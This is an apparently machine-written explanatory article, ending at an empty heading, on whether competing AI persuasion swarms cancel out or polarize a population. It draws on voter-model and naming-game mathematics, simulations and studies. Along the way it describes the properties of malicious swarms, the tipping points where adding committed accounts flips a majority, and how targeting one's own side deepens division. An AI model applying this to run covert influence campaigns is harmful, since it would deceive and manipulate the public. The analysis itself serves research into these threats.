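# Competing AI persuasion swarms: do they cancel out or polarize a population?

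## What it means for opposed campaigns to cancel out or to polarize

A persuasion swarm is a large group of AI agents that work together to change what a population thinks or does. Suppose two swarms address the same public, one in favour of a referendum proposal and one against it. Their efforts might cancel out, leaving opinion roughly where it was. They might also polarize the public, with each swarm persuading a different part of it, so that people who used to disagree mildly end up far apart. Both can happen in the same contest.

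There is little direct evidence about how competing AI swarms affect a population. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that anyone yet runs fully autonomous swarms at scale, let alone two against each other. Researchers instead have mathematical models of opinion, studies of opposing human campaigns, experiments in which an AI system tries to persuade people, and simulations in which language models persuade one another. This work comes from several disciplines, which use some of the same words, especially "polarization", to mean different things.

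### Swarms, botnets and human campaigns

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define a malicious swarm by five properties in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article that warns of fabricated consensus and proposes defences. The agents keep persistent identities and memories. They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies. They need little human oversight, and they can work across several platforms. One such agent might chat in a gardening forum for months, remember whom it has argued with, drop an argument that fails to persuade, and pass the lesson on to several hundred other accounts that write in different styles. "Malicious" describes the operator's purpose, so a swarm that promotes vaccination could have the same five properties.

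The accounts in a botnet, the older kind of automated network, follow rigid scripts and post or boost the same material so often that a platform's ranking system promotes it. Detectors also use that regularity to find botnets.

The line between a swarm and a human campaign that uses AI text is less sharp. In their later paper, on Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of AI autonomy. At the first, people use a model to write, translate or vary their messages. At the second, people still direct the operation, but through many synthetic personas with distinct identities. At the third, the agents themselves respond to engagement, change messages or targets and coordinate across accounts with less supervision. The fourth, which remains speculative, is a system that also revises its own intermediate goals. A swarm consists of many AI agents with lasting identities that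 coordinate, adapt to feedback and pursue one influence goal, so neither a high volume of messages nor a set of fake accounts reposting central messages on a timetable is enough. Schroeder and colleagues expect mixed teams of humans and AI to appear before any fully autonomous system.

### Opinion networks and committed agents

Much of the theory about such contests comes from opinion dynamics, a field between physics and sociology that *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews at length. The field models a population as a network in which each member is a node and each link shows who hears whom. Every member holds an opinion, which may be a plain yes or no, or a number from −1 (firmly against) to +1 (firmly for). A rule determines how a member's opinion changes when they hear someone else's.

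In the voter model, one of the simplest of these systems, the computer repeatedly picks a member at random and gives it the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (2007) adds zealots, members that never change their opinion but whose neighbours can still copy it. Such a member is a committed agent, which physicists also call a "stubborn agent" or "inflexible". All other members are ordinary agents.

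Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, put two opposed committed groups into one network. Members of these groups differed from everyone else only in their commitment, and spoke no more often or forcefully. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) applies the idea to populations of language models, using agents that always produce one convention and never update.

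The committed-agent model describes a swarm very well in one respect, since no reply from a human will talk a swarm's agent out of its goal. But the agent also changes its arguments, chooses whom to approach and can post all day. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, modelled committed members who also pushed their opinion more often than others did. These activists could win a population over with an order of magnitude fewer members than a randomly chosen committed minority needed. A threshold calculated for agents that are only committed therefore probably overstates how many agents a real swarm would need.

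A contest is two opposed campaigns targeting the same population. It is symmetric if the two sides have equal numbers, budgets and skill. In models, the sides are usually equal in only some of these respects. In *Role of Zealots on the Adaptive Voter Model* (2021), "symmetric" means equal numbers of opposed zealots. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) gave both sides the same budget and price per message. Neither arrangement guarantees that the two sides are equally persuasive.

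### Four outcomes, and ten people to measure them on

Two campaigns *neutralize* each other if they leave the average opinion where it would have been without either of them. They *polarize* the public if they widen the spread of opinion or gather opinions at two opposed poles, whatever happens to the average. They *fragment* the public if they split it into several groups that no longer influence one another. They *radicalize* people if they make their opinions more extreme or make them more ready to act on those opinions.

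Neutralizing is a fact about the average alone, and the average reveals very little about the other three. Measuring spread takes a second number. The usual choice, and the one Nasim and Fay use, is the variance:

P = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

N is the number of people, xᵢ is the opinion of person i, and x̄ is the mean opinion. The formula squares each person's distance from the mean and averages the squares. Extremity is the average distance from the neutral point, which is 0 on this scale. An example with ten people is enough to show how the three numbers can vary separately.

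| Ten people | Mean | Variance | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly spaced from −1 to +1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Three at −0.8, four at 0, three at +0.8 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Five at −1, five at +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All at +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first four groups have the same mean. If two campaigns moved the ten people from the first row to the fourth, their effects on the average would cancel exactly, and an observer who tracked only the average would miss that the group had become as polarized as the scale allows.

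The bottom row is radicalization without polarization, where everyone holds the same extreme view. Psychologists have long used the term "group polarization" for movement in this direction, when members of a discussion group all shift further the way they were already leaning. Political scientists mostly use "polarization" to mean something else, which is one reason researchers in the two fields misunderstand each other.

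Variance is also nearly the same for the second row and the third, although the second is a smooth range of views and the third is three camps. To count camps, Starnini and colleagues describe an "effective number of opinions", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared group shares. It is 10 for the even spread and about 2.9 for the three camps. To establish fragmentation in the full sense, one also has to know whether the camps still listen to each other.

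Researchers agree that consensus is the least polarized state and that two equal groups at opposite poles is the most polarized. Starnini and colleagues find no agreed ranking for the cases in between, though they suggest the even spread as a sensible dividing line between consensus and polarization. In a large population, the even spread has a variance of one third. With only ten people, the variance is 0.41 because the two at the ends carry more weight. *SimPol* (2026) uses a list of nine senses of polarization in a single distribution, none of which implies the others.

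The choice of measure can determine in advance whether opposed campaigns appear to cancel out or to polarize a population. If five people are at −0.2 and five at +0.2, the group is as two-peaked as a group can be, but its variance is only 0.04. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) examines a model in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. The variance always shrinks to zero, which suggests growing agreement, while a measure of two-peakedness settles at a fixed value above zero that depends on the network, which suggests lasting division in the same run.

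Measures of polarization also disagree in survey data. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a study of political attitudes in 155 countries, compares spread, two-peakedness and alignment (how far opinions on different issues go together). Spread and two-peakedness correlated at −0.31 across countries, so countries with a wider range of views were, if anything, slightly less likely to have two camps. The data were too weak to rank countries by two-peakedness, and the study presents the disagreement among the measures as its result.

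### Yes-or-no votes, and dislike of the other side

Some models relevant to opposed campaigns allow only two opinions. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) measures polarization as distance from consensus, ½ − |p − ½|, where p is the share of people who say yes. Among ten voters, unanimity scores 0, a nine-to-one split scores 0.1, and an even split scores the maximum, 0.5. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which ranks all splits in the same order.

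With only two answers, though, the average determines the spread, so at any one moment such a model cannot produce the table's result of an unmoved average with a wider spread around it. And if a campaign brings a public that is nine to one against it back to an even split, the index jumps to its maximum, even though nobody needs to feel more strongly than before. Whether that counts as polarization is debatable, which matters when interpreting results from yes-or-no models.

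Affective polarization, which none of these measures captures, is dislike of the other side. American researchers usually measure it as the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. Kunievsky notes that it can rise while views on policy stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one treatment lowered affective polarization by about 6 points but had no detectable effect on the polarization of attitudes.

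Conversations with AI can shift these feelings, at least briefly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 500 American partisans talk for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Participants' warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points. That study had no control group. A later study in the same series did, and warmth rose immediately after the conversation, but most of the gain had faded within a week.

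Disliking the other side is also different from being ready to act against it. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed which posts people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election, in a trial with 9,386 users. The thermometer gap, which had grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, but support for partisan violence did not detectably change. So a contest between swarms could make the two camps more hostile without changing the mean or variance of opinion on a policy, and that hostility might or might not lead to action.

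### What decides the outcome

If one campaign sends the same ten evenly spaced people a message at −1 and the other sends them a message at +1, the result depends heavily on how people respond to messages they dislike.

If everyone moves a tenth of the way toward each message, the two pulls together bring each person a fifth of the way toward the middle. The mean stays at 0 and the variance falls from 0.41 to 0.26, so the campaigns cancel out and also reduce disagreement. People might instead move a tenth of the way toward the message on their own side and ignore the other. This is a mild form of biased assimilation, the tendency to move toward messages one already leans toward and to discount or recoil from the rest. The mean would still be 0, but the variance would rise to 0.44 and climb toward 1 if the campaigns continued.

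A third rule is bounded confidence, under which people respond only to opinions close enough to their own. With a limit of 0.5, the three outermost people on each side drift to the poles, while the four in the middle stay where they are because both campaigns are too far from their opinions to influence them. The population fragments, even though the messages are the same and the mean is still 0.

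Whom each campaign reaches can matter as much as people's psychology. If everyone is open-minded again, but the −1 campaign reaches only people below zero and the +1 campaign reaches only people above zero, the variance goes to 0.44, exactly as it did with biased assimilation. Measuring opinions before and after the campaigns therefore can't show whether people refused to listen to the other side or never heard it, and the two problems would need quite different remedies.

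Whether the two sides are evenly matched mostly affects the average opinion. If both messages reach all ten open-minded people but the +1 campaign pulls twice as hard, the mean moves to 0.1, in that campaign's favor, while the variance drops to 0.20, which means the public is more united than before.

All of these figures compare opinions at the end with opinions at the beginning. Neutralizing is instead defined by comparison with what would have happened without any campaign, and the two comparisons can give very different results. Nasim and Fay ran their populations of language models with no campaigners and found baseline drift, a change in opinion that occurs without a campaign. The mean shifted by −0.15 to +0.15 on a scale from −1 to +1, depending on the claim under discussion. The variance fell on every claim, by 29 to 45 percent. The drop from 0.41 to 0.26 in the open-minded example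 is 36 percent, which is within that range, so an observer without the matched runs could credit the two campaigns with convergence that would have happened without them.

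## Unmovable advocates on both sides of the voter model

In the voter model, each agent holds one of two opinions, yes or no, and a randomly picked agent copies the opinion of a random neighbour. The model is simple enough to calculate exactly how two opposed groups of committed agents affect a population. In a population of N agents, N of these updates make a round, so each agent gets one chance per round, on average, to change its opinion. The model doesn't include arguments or agents' confidence in their opinions. An agent with seven yes-neighbours out of ten copies a yes with probability 0.7, whereas an agent that followed the local majority would choose yes every time.

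Without committed agents, every finite population eventually becomes unanimous, because unanimity is the only state that no update can change. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, an opinion's probability of winning equals its starting share, so a population that starts at 70 percent yes ends unanimously yes in 70 percent of runs. The yes share averaged over many runs therefore stays at 70 percent, although each run ends at 0 or 100 percent.

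### The average follows the committed agents

In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, the physicists Mobilia, Petersen and Redner added committed agents on both sides. In the version easiest to solve, everyone is a neighbour of everyone else.

Write z+ and z− for the shares of the population committed to yes and to no, s for the share of ordinary agents, and n for the share who are ordinary and currently say yes. The yes side gains a member when an update picks an ordinary no-agent, who then copies any yes-agent. It loses one when an ordinary yes-agent copies any no-agent. The rates are:

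gain = (s − n)(n + z+)

loss = n(s − n + z−)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

net gain = s·z+ − n(z+ + z−)

The term n(s − n), which stands for ordinary agents copying one another, appears in both lines and drops out. Conversation among ordinary agents can move opinion by luck in a single run, but on average it pushes in neither direction, and only the committed agents do. The net gain reaches zero when the ordinary agents divide in the same proportion as the committed ones. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the average opinion is then:

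m* = (z+ − z−)/(z+ + z−)

The paper simulated 1,000 agents, 180 of them committed, and divided the 180 in five different ways. The results matched the solutions to the equations.

| Committed to yes | Committed to no | Average opinion | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 50% |
| 120 | 60 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 135 | 45 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 144 | 36 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 162 | 18 | 0.80 | 90% |

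The average depends only on the ratio between the sides, so it stays the same if both double their numbers. An extra agent also shifts the average more when it joins the weaker side. In the bottom row, adding 18 agents to the no side would raise its share from 10 to 18 percent, while adding them to the yes side would raise its share from 90 to only 91 percent.

The formula does not include the starting split, so equal campaigns cancel out only if the public starts evenly divided. In that case, the average is zero with or without them. If 90 percent of the public starts at yes, the expected yes share would stay at 90 percent without campaigns, but two equal campaigns would lower it to 50 percent, a gain of 40 points for the unpopular side.

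This happens faster when there are more committed agents. Each round, the gap between the current average and its final value shrinks by a fraction z+ + z−. With 32 committed agents per side among 1,000, the gap halves in about 11 rounds, compared with about 350 rounds with one per side.

### How far opinion wanders

The average describes many runs or a long stretch of time. At any one moment, opinion in a single population can be some way off it. For equal sides with Z committed agents each, the probability of finding the ordinary agents at balance m (their yes share minus their no share) is:

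P(m) ∝ (1/s − m²)^(Z−1)

With one committed agent per side, the exponent is zero and every value of m is equally likely. *The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) derives the exact result for any finite population. If there are n ordinary agents, each of the n + 1 possible vote counts has probability 1/(n + 1), so an even split is no more likely than unanimity.

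With more committed agents, the distribution becomes a bell curve around zero, with a variance of roughly 1/[2s(Z − 1)]. For 1,000 voters with 32 committed agents on each side, s is 0.936, so the variance is 1/(2 × 0.936 × 31), or 0.017, and the standard deviation is 0.13. The yes share among ordinary agents is then within about six and a half points of 50 percent two thirds of the time and rarely leaves the range from 37 to 63 percent.

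The population size hardly matters. The standard deviations below follow from Braha and de Aguiar's exact formula.

| Committed agents per side | 1,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The fluctuations shrink as 1/√Z, so 64 committed agents in total hold a million voters near an even split about as firmly as they hold a thousand, though the million take far longer to get there because the committed agents make up a much smaller share of the conversations. The share of the population that must be committed to keep opinion within a given range therefore falls as 1/N. The paper's closing discussion gives 1/√N, which does not follow from its result.

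Large majorities also become rare. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner estimate that the wait until a given majority first appears grows exponentially with the number of committed agents, so doubling that number roughly squares the wait. They suggest this may be why so many democracies have narrow majorities, and plot their simulations beside US presidential election results from 1876 to 2004. The resemblance is loose, and parties that adjust their platforms to win votes would also produce close elections.

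### A divided public without fixed camps

These bell curves are consistent with a polarized population, despite having a single peak. Starnini and colleagues warn that the peaks in such a distribution describe head counts over time, while polarization concerns how opinions are distributed among people. Two peaks mean the population is nearly unanimous at most moments and occasionally flips from one side to the other. A single narrow peak at zero means about half the people say yes and half say no at almost every moment, which is as divided as a population with two opinions can be. Adding equal numbers of committed agents to both sides holds the public closer to that even division.

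The people on each side of the division keep changing, though. In simulations on a square grid, with 1,000 voters and five committed agents per side, an ordinary agent changed its opinion about once every five rounds. The two campaigns cancel out in the average opinion (given an even start) and prevent consensus, but the result differs from most descriptions of a polarized society, in which people stay in their camps.

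Camps last longer when agents hear only their neighbours. If the agents form a ring and the committed ones are scattered at random, about half of the stretches between them have committed agents of the same side at both ends. Everyone in such a stretch eventually adopts that side's opinion and never changes again. In the other stretches, a single boundary between yes and no wanders back and forth. So the same two campaigns, with the same numbers, leave some stretches permanently settled and others contested.

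The distance between opponents also matters. When two opposed committed agents were adjacent on the grid, their effects largely cancelled out, and the ordinary agents were nearly unanimous most of the time. Two agents placed far apart had a much stronger effect. Swarms whose accounts mostly argued with one another in the same threads might resemble the adjacent agents and have little influence on anyone further away. Mobilia and Georgiev solved a related model in *Voting and Catalytic Processes with Inhomogeneities*, where zealots have adjustable strength and can waver. A single zealot on a line or a plane eventually wins over everyone. With two opposed zealots on a line, the average opinion changes steadily from one to the other and levels off beyond them.

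A swarm's accounts may also reach far more people than an ordinary person does. Braha and de Aguiar consider random networks of n ordinary agents with about d contacts each, where every committed agent is linked to everybody. The committed agents' influence is then (n − 1)/d times what it would be in a fully mixed population. Among 10,001 ordinary agents with 100 contacts each, the factor is 100, so one committed agent per side has the influence of 100, and the standard deviation falls from 0.58 to 0.07. The result assumes, as an approximation, that a person's contacts are a fair sample of the population, which is doubtful for people who choose their friends.

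### Opinions on a scale

A yes-or-no model can't show people becoming more extreme, because that requires opinions on a scale. In models with such a scale, people usually move part of the way toward whomever they hear. Under this rule alone, a connected population converges on a single opinion.

*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (Acemoglu, Como and colleagues, 2010) models a population in which some members, the committed agents, never change their opinions. An ordinary agent meets neighbours at random times and moves a fraction θ of the way toward the neighbour's opinion. If θ is 1, the agent copies the neighbour outright, and the model becomes the voter model. The paper proves that if two disagreeing committed agents can both influence a person, directly or through other people, that person's opinion keeps changing forever and never settles into agreement with anyone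 else's. Each person's opinion still has a stable long-run average.

The smallest example has one ordinary agent between committed agents at 0 and 1. At each meeting, the ordinary agent moves a fraction θ of the way toward the other agent's opinion. If it moves halfway, its opinion keeps moving between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely in the long run. Its opinion varies less if it moves less at each meeting. The variance over time is θ/[4(2 − θ)], which is 0.083 for θ = 0.5 and 0.013 for θ = 0.1. The long-run average is ½ in both cases.

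In a larger network, each person's long-run average opinion is a weighted mix of the committed agents' opinions. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) reaches the same conclusion for people who repeatedly average their neighbours' views, and compares the network to an electrical circuit. Committed agents fix the voltage at certain points, and everyone else's opinion is the voltage at their own point in the circuit. The analysis also suggests that well-connected agents make good advocates for a campaign, because its opinion then spreads faster.

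Even when both sides have the same number of committed agents, their positions in the network can determine whether they cancel out. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a star-shaped network, in which everyone is connected only to a central member, with two opposing committed agents. If one holds the centre and the other sits at the edge, all the ordinary agents end up with the central agent's opinion. If both sit at the edge, they neutralize each other, and the ordinary agents average out halfway between them.

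In another of the paper's examples, a single link joins two communities. All agents within a community are connected to each other, and each community contains one committed agent, with an opinion of −1 in one and +1 in the other. With 12 agents in total, most ordinary agents average −0.8 in the first community and +0.8 in the second, while the two at the ends of the link average −0.6 and +0.6. As the communities grow, these averages approach the committed agents' positions, and the paper describes the network as polarizing. The average across all agents remains zero.

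This outcome depends on the bottleneck between the groups. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that if people influence one another much faster than the committed agents' influence reaches them, nearly everyone has almost the same long-run average opinion. Several standard kinds of large random network meet that condition when the committed agents have few enough links. People can still disagree at any given moment, because the result only covers their averages over time.

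Ordinary people may have some stubbornness of their own, too. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Starnini and colleagues review, each person has a fixed predisposition u, often taken to be their starting opinion, and returns to it partly at every step:

new opinion = λ × (weighted average of the opinions they hear) + (1 − λ) × u

A person with λ = 0.8 and a predisposition of −0.5, whose contacts average +0.5, moves to an opinion of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Because people are constantly pulled toward different predispositions, their opinions can stay apart indefinitely, even in a connected network without any campaign.

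### Two swarms and two communities

Starnini and colleagues also describe a 1968 model by Taylor in which people average one another's opinions while fixed outside sources pull on them. It is a natural template for two swarms. The example below is an original calculation that uses this template with invented weights to show the mechanism.

Two communities are the same size. In each round, members of the first move a fraction p of the way toward a swarm at +1 and a fraction q of the way toward the other community. Members of the second do the same with a swarm at −1. By symmetry the communities settle at x and −x, where the swarm's pull outward, p(1 − x), equals the other community's pull back, 2qx. Solving for x gives:

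x = p/(p + 2q)

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.01, the communities settle at +0.71 and −0.71. If both swarms double their budgets, so that p = 0.1, the communities settle at ±0.83. The population average is zero in both cases. If each swarm instead divides its effort equally between the communities, everyone hears equally from both sides, and the whole population settles at 0.

| Campaigns | First community | Second community | Mean | Variance |
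|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each swarm targets one community | +0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Same targeting, both budgets doubled | +0.83 | −0.83 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Each swarm reaches both communities equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted, only the +1 budget doubled | +0.85 | −0.69 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Equal reach, only the +1 budget doubled | +0.33 | +0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

As with the ten people in the earlier example, the variance under equal campaigns depends on whether people hear both sides. Contact between the communities also reduces the split between them. If q rises to 0.05, the targeted swarms hold them at only ±0.33.

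In the last two rows, one swarm has twice its rival's budget. If both swarms address everybody, the richer one moves the mean to 0.33, which matches the voter model's formula for a two-to-one advantage. If they stick to their own communities, it moves the mean by only 0.08, because it directs most of its extra effort at people it has largely won already. A campaign that wants to shift the average would therefore do better to reach beyond its own side, though it has reason to stay there if it wants to keep its supporters loyal or make them more extreme.

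Without the swarms, the communities in this version would converge completely, which makes the no-campaign baseline look better than it should. Suppose people also have predispositions, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, of +0.5 in one community and −0.5 in the other, and move 5% of the way back toward them each round. With the original values of p and q, the communities settle at ±0.36 with no campaign. The same total effort widens this division to ±0.63 when the swarms are targeted and narrows it to ±0.21 when they reach everyone.

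### What the models leave out

In the basic voter model, committed agents and ordinary people are all equally persuasive. Unequal skill is easy to add to the formula for the average. If people are twice as likely to copy the yes side's agents, each of those agents counts as two, and equal numbers produce an average of 0.33 instead of zero. This matters a lot for AI swarms, because rivals with equal numbers of accounts may use models of very different ability.

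Messages have no content in any of these models. A committed agent always pulls toward the same point with the same strength, however often it repeats itself. A real swarm could instead adopt a moderate position that its opponents' supporters would find easier to accept.

The models also simplify how people respond. In the voter model, an agent copies a single neighbour. If people instead needed to hear an opinion several times before adopting it, small changes in a campaign's size could shift the opinion of a whole population. In the averaging models, people always move toward what they hear, however much they dislike it. If messages from the other side made them move away, campaigns that reached everyone could drive the communities apart instead of bringing them to the middle.

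## Two committed minorities and the tipping point between them

In the voter model, an agent adopts an opinion after hearing it once. In the naming game, an agent who hears a new opinion keeps the old one too, and drops one of them only after a further encounter. This difference creates a tipping point in the size of a committed minority. A minority just below that size changes few people's opinions, but a slightly larger one wins over almost everyone. When two equal minorities oppose each other, the same effect determines whether an existing majority survives.

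### How the naming game works

Researchers built the naming game to study how a population comes to agree on one word for a thing. Xie and colleagues used a version with two opinions, in which each agent holds A, B or both. At every step, the computer picks a random speaker and one of the speaker's neighbours as the listener. The speaker voices one opinion, choosing at random if it holds both. If the speaker voices A, the result depends on what the listener already holds:

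| Listener holds | Result |
|---|---|
| A | Both agents now hold only A |
| B | The listener now holds both; the speaker stays the same |
| Both | Both agents now hold only A |

The rules for voicing B mirror these. Committed agents speak and listen like anyone else but never change.

Suppose Maria holds A and Tom holds B. Maria voices A, and Tom now holds both. If he next listens to another A-holder, he drops B and has switched sides, but if he listens to a B-holder, he drops A and returns to B. He also drops A if he voices B to someone who holds it. In a crowd that mostly holds B, he will usually return to B before a second A-holder reaches him.

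In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, a pair of equations describes the average course of events. Write a and b for the shares of the population who are ordinary agents holding only A or only B, u for the share holding both, and pA and pB for the two committed shares. Then:

rate of change of a = −ab + u² + au + (3/2)·pA·u − pB·a

The equation for b is the same with A and B swapped. The first term counts A-holders who hear B from an ordinary B-holder and then hold both. The next two terms count agents who held both and settle on A after meeting each other or an A-holder. Committed A agents convert holders of both at a rate of 3/2 because they always succeed as speakers and succeed half the time as listeners, when the other agent says A. The last term counts A-holders who hear B from a committed agent.

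In this model, conversations among ordinary agents favour whichever opinion is ahead, because au is larger than bu when a is larger than b. A majority therefore tends to grow even without any committed members. In the voter model, these conversations produce no net change on average.

### One committed minority

In the simplest case, a minority is committed to A and everyone else starts at B. Zhang, Lim and Szymanski (2012), in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks*, put the tipping point at 9.79 percent of a fully connected population. Below that, the time the minority needs to win grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population it effectively never wins. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size, so a population of a million takes about twice as long to convert as one of a thousand.

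Fewer committed agents are needed to reach the tipping point when people have fewer contacts. Zhang and colleagues found that the tipping point falls to about 5 percent when people have four neighbours on average.

### Two equal minorities

Xie and colleagues gave both opinions committed supporters and mapped the outcome for each combination of sizes. When both minorities are small enough, the population has two stable states, one with an A majority and one with a B majority, and it settles into one or the other depending on where it starts. Outside this region of small minorities, the population moves to a single stable state wherever it starts. The region narrows as both minorities grow and ends at a cusp, where each minority's share of the population is pA = pB = √10 − 3, or about 0.1623.

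The equations have an exact solution when the two committed minorities are equal. If each makes up a share p of the population, with p below the cusp, the majority opinion leads by √(1 − 6p − p²), and the share of people holding both opinions is p. The table applies these formulas, and the corresponding one for 20 percent, to a population that initially agrees on one opinion. Committed agents count toward their side. The original opinion scores +1, its rival −1, and holding both 0.

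| Committed per side | Original opinion | Rival opinion | Both | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 89% | 6% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 76% | 14% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 15% | 56% | 29% | 15% | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 16% | 48% | 36% | 16% | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 43% | 43% | 14% | 0 | 0.86 |

Small equal campaigns nearly cancel out. At 5 percent per side, the mean opinion falls from 1 to 0.84. Most of that drop comes from the rival's committed agents, who would lower the mean to 0.90 without persuading anybody. As the campaigns grow, more ordinary people are persuaded to join the losing side, and the spread of opinion widens long before the majority changes. At 20 percent per side, the original majority no longer has an advantage.

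An arms race therefore helps the less popular opinion in this model. If both sides grow in step from 10 to 20 percent, the majority loses its whole lead. In the voter model, by contrast, doubling both sides does not change the long-run average.

In a finite population, chance can still overturn a majority below the cusp. Xie and colleagues estimate that the time this takes grows as exp[(0.1623 − p)^1.3 × N], up to constants, so doubling the population roughly squares that time. Close to the cusp, it is short enough to observe. With 15.4 percent committed on each side, their simulated population repeatedly switched between an A majority and a B majority. With 20 percent, which is above the cusp, it fluctuated around an even mixture.

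They suggest that competing committed groups may help explain why the United States has not reached a consensus on human-caused climate change. The even mixture resembles such a deadlock, but the model's ordinary agents keep changing their minds, which committed partisans generally don't.

### What a challenger needs against a defender

Committed agents may also defend an established opinion. The thresholds below come from solving the same equations numerically for a fully connected population in which all ordinary agents start with that opinion.

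| Defender's committed share | Share the challenger needs | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 9.8 points |
| 5% | 11.1% | 6.1 points |
| 10% | 12.9% | 2.9 points |
| 15% | 15.3% | 0.3 points |

A defender who commits 10 percent of the population to the established opinion raises the challenger's threshold by only about three percentage points. The effect is small because those agents already held that opinion, and committing them only stops them from wavering.

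If committed defenders of the established opinion make up 10 percent of the population and committed challengers make up 12 percent, the population settles with 67 percent holding only the established opinion and 19 percent holding only the challengers' opinion. If the challengers make up 13 percent instead, 78 percent of the population ends up holding only their opinion. In the voter model, the same one-point increase would raise the challengers' expected share from about 55 to 57 percent.

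Xie and colleagues simulated a similar case on a random network of 200 agents with an average of six neighbours each. When each side had 10 percent of the agents committed to it, the established majority was still in place after 2,500 time steps. When the challenger's committed share was raised to 12.5 percent, the population switched to the challenger's opinion within 250 steps. That share is slightly below the 12.9 percent needed in a fully connected population, as expected in a sparser network.

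The sudden jump disappears once either side has more than 16.23 percent. Above that, the larger minority leads, and adding agents brings gradual gains. A swarm operator would have strong reasons to add a few more accounts near the tipping point, but would get much less from the same effort well past it.

### More than two sides

A small committed minority can make it easier for a rival minority to take over. *Divide-and-conquer policy in the Naming Game* (Ma, Cross and colleagues, 2023) studies a population in which one minority is committed to A, another is committed to C, and everyone else starts at B without being committed to it. As C's minority grows from zero to about 7.7 percent of the population, A needs fewer committed agents to take over, because C's agents also draw people away from B. Beyond that point, A needs more committed agents as C grows, because A and C are mainly competing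 with each other.

Ma and colleagues also kept the combined size of A's committed rivals fixed and divided them among more and more opinions. At first this made it easier for A to dominate, since no single rival was strong, but dividing them too finely made it harder again because the small groups did little to weaken B. For a given number of rival opinions, A needed fewer agents when its rivals differed more in size, provided that none was larger than A.

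A separate set of simulations used 1,000 agents connected in networks, with some committed supporters for every opinion. More rival opinions again lowered the threshold for the largest group. The threshold was slightly lower in networks with a few highly connected hubs than in purely random ones, and considerably higher in networks made of tight clusters, where opinions became entrenched. Tight clusters are common in real social networks, so thresholds for fully mixed populations may understate how hard it is to move a whole public.

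Low, Fung and colleagues (2024), in *Carthago Delenda Est*, simulated opposing bots in a more detailed imitation of Twitter. Their 1,000 agents post, like, repost and reply on a daily schedule modelled on real users. Each human agent has some resistance to changing its stance. Messages on its own side strengthen this resistance, and other messages weaken it. When the resistance gives way, the agent picks a stance at random from the posts it has recently seen, with more weight on views similar to its own and, to a lesser degree, on popular posts.

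The starting stances came from the Twitter debate on wearing masks in March 2020, when most users who took a stance were in favour. In most scenarios, 100 of the agents were bots that never changed their stance. The table gives average counts over 20 runs of 28 simulated days, and means and variances calculated from those counts by scoring the stances as −1, 0 and +1.

| Scenario | Against | Neutral | For | Mean | Variance |
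|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 139 | 129 | 732 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| No bots | 12 | 61 | 926 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Bots half against, half for | 196 | 8 | 796 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Bots split equally three ways | 115 | 228 | 658 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Four bots against for every one in favour | 540 | 7 | 452 | −0.09 | 0.98 |
| All bots against | 760 | 6 | 234 | −0.53 | 0.72 |

Without bots, the population drifts toward near-unanimity. With bots split evenly between the two poles, the mean ended at 0.60 instead of 0.91, and the variance was six times as high. The equal campaigns preserved a minority that would otherwise have almost disappeared. The 139 opponents at the start included 50 bots, so the number of human opponents rose from 89 to 146. The campaigns seem to cancel out if one compares only the end with the start, because the mean hardly moves.

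The equal campaigns for both poles also left only 8 neutral agents, compared with 61 without bots. Giving a third of the bots a neutral stance raised that number to 228 and reduced the variance to 0.48. Promoting the middle ground therefore reduced polarization in this simulation, though most simpler models have no neutral stance to promote.

Low and colleagues note that longer runs might end differently, and that opponents could eventually win everyone over even when the bots are evenly split between the poles. They set some important quantities by judgement, including how strongly people resist changing their stance. They set the share of bots at 10 percent to make the effects easy to see, and cite estimates of 5 to 27 percent for Twitter. Their main scenarios did not vary that share, so those scenarios cannot show a tipping point like the one in the naming game.

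### Tests on people and language models

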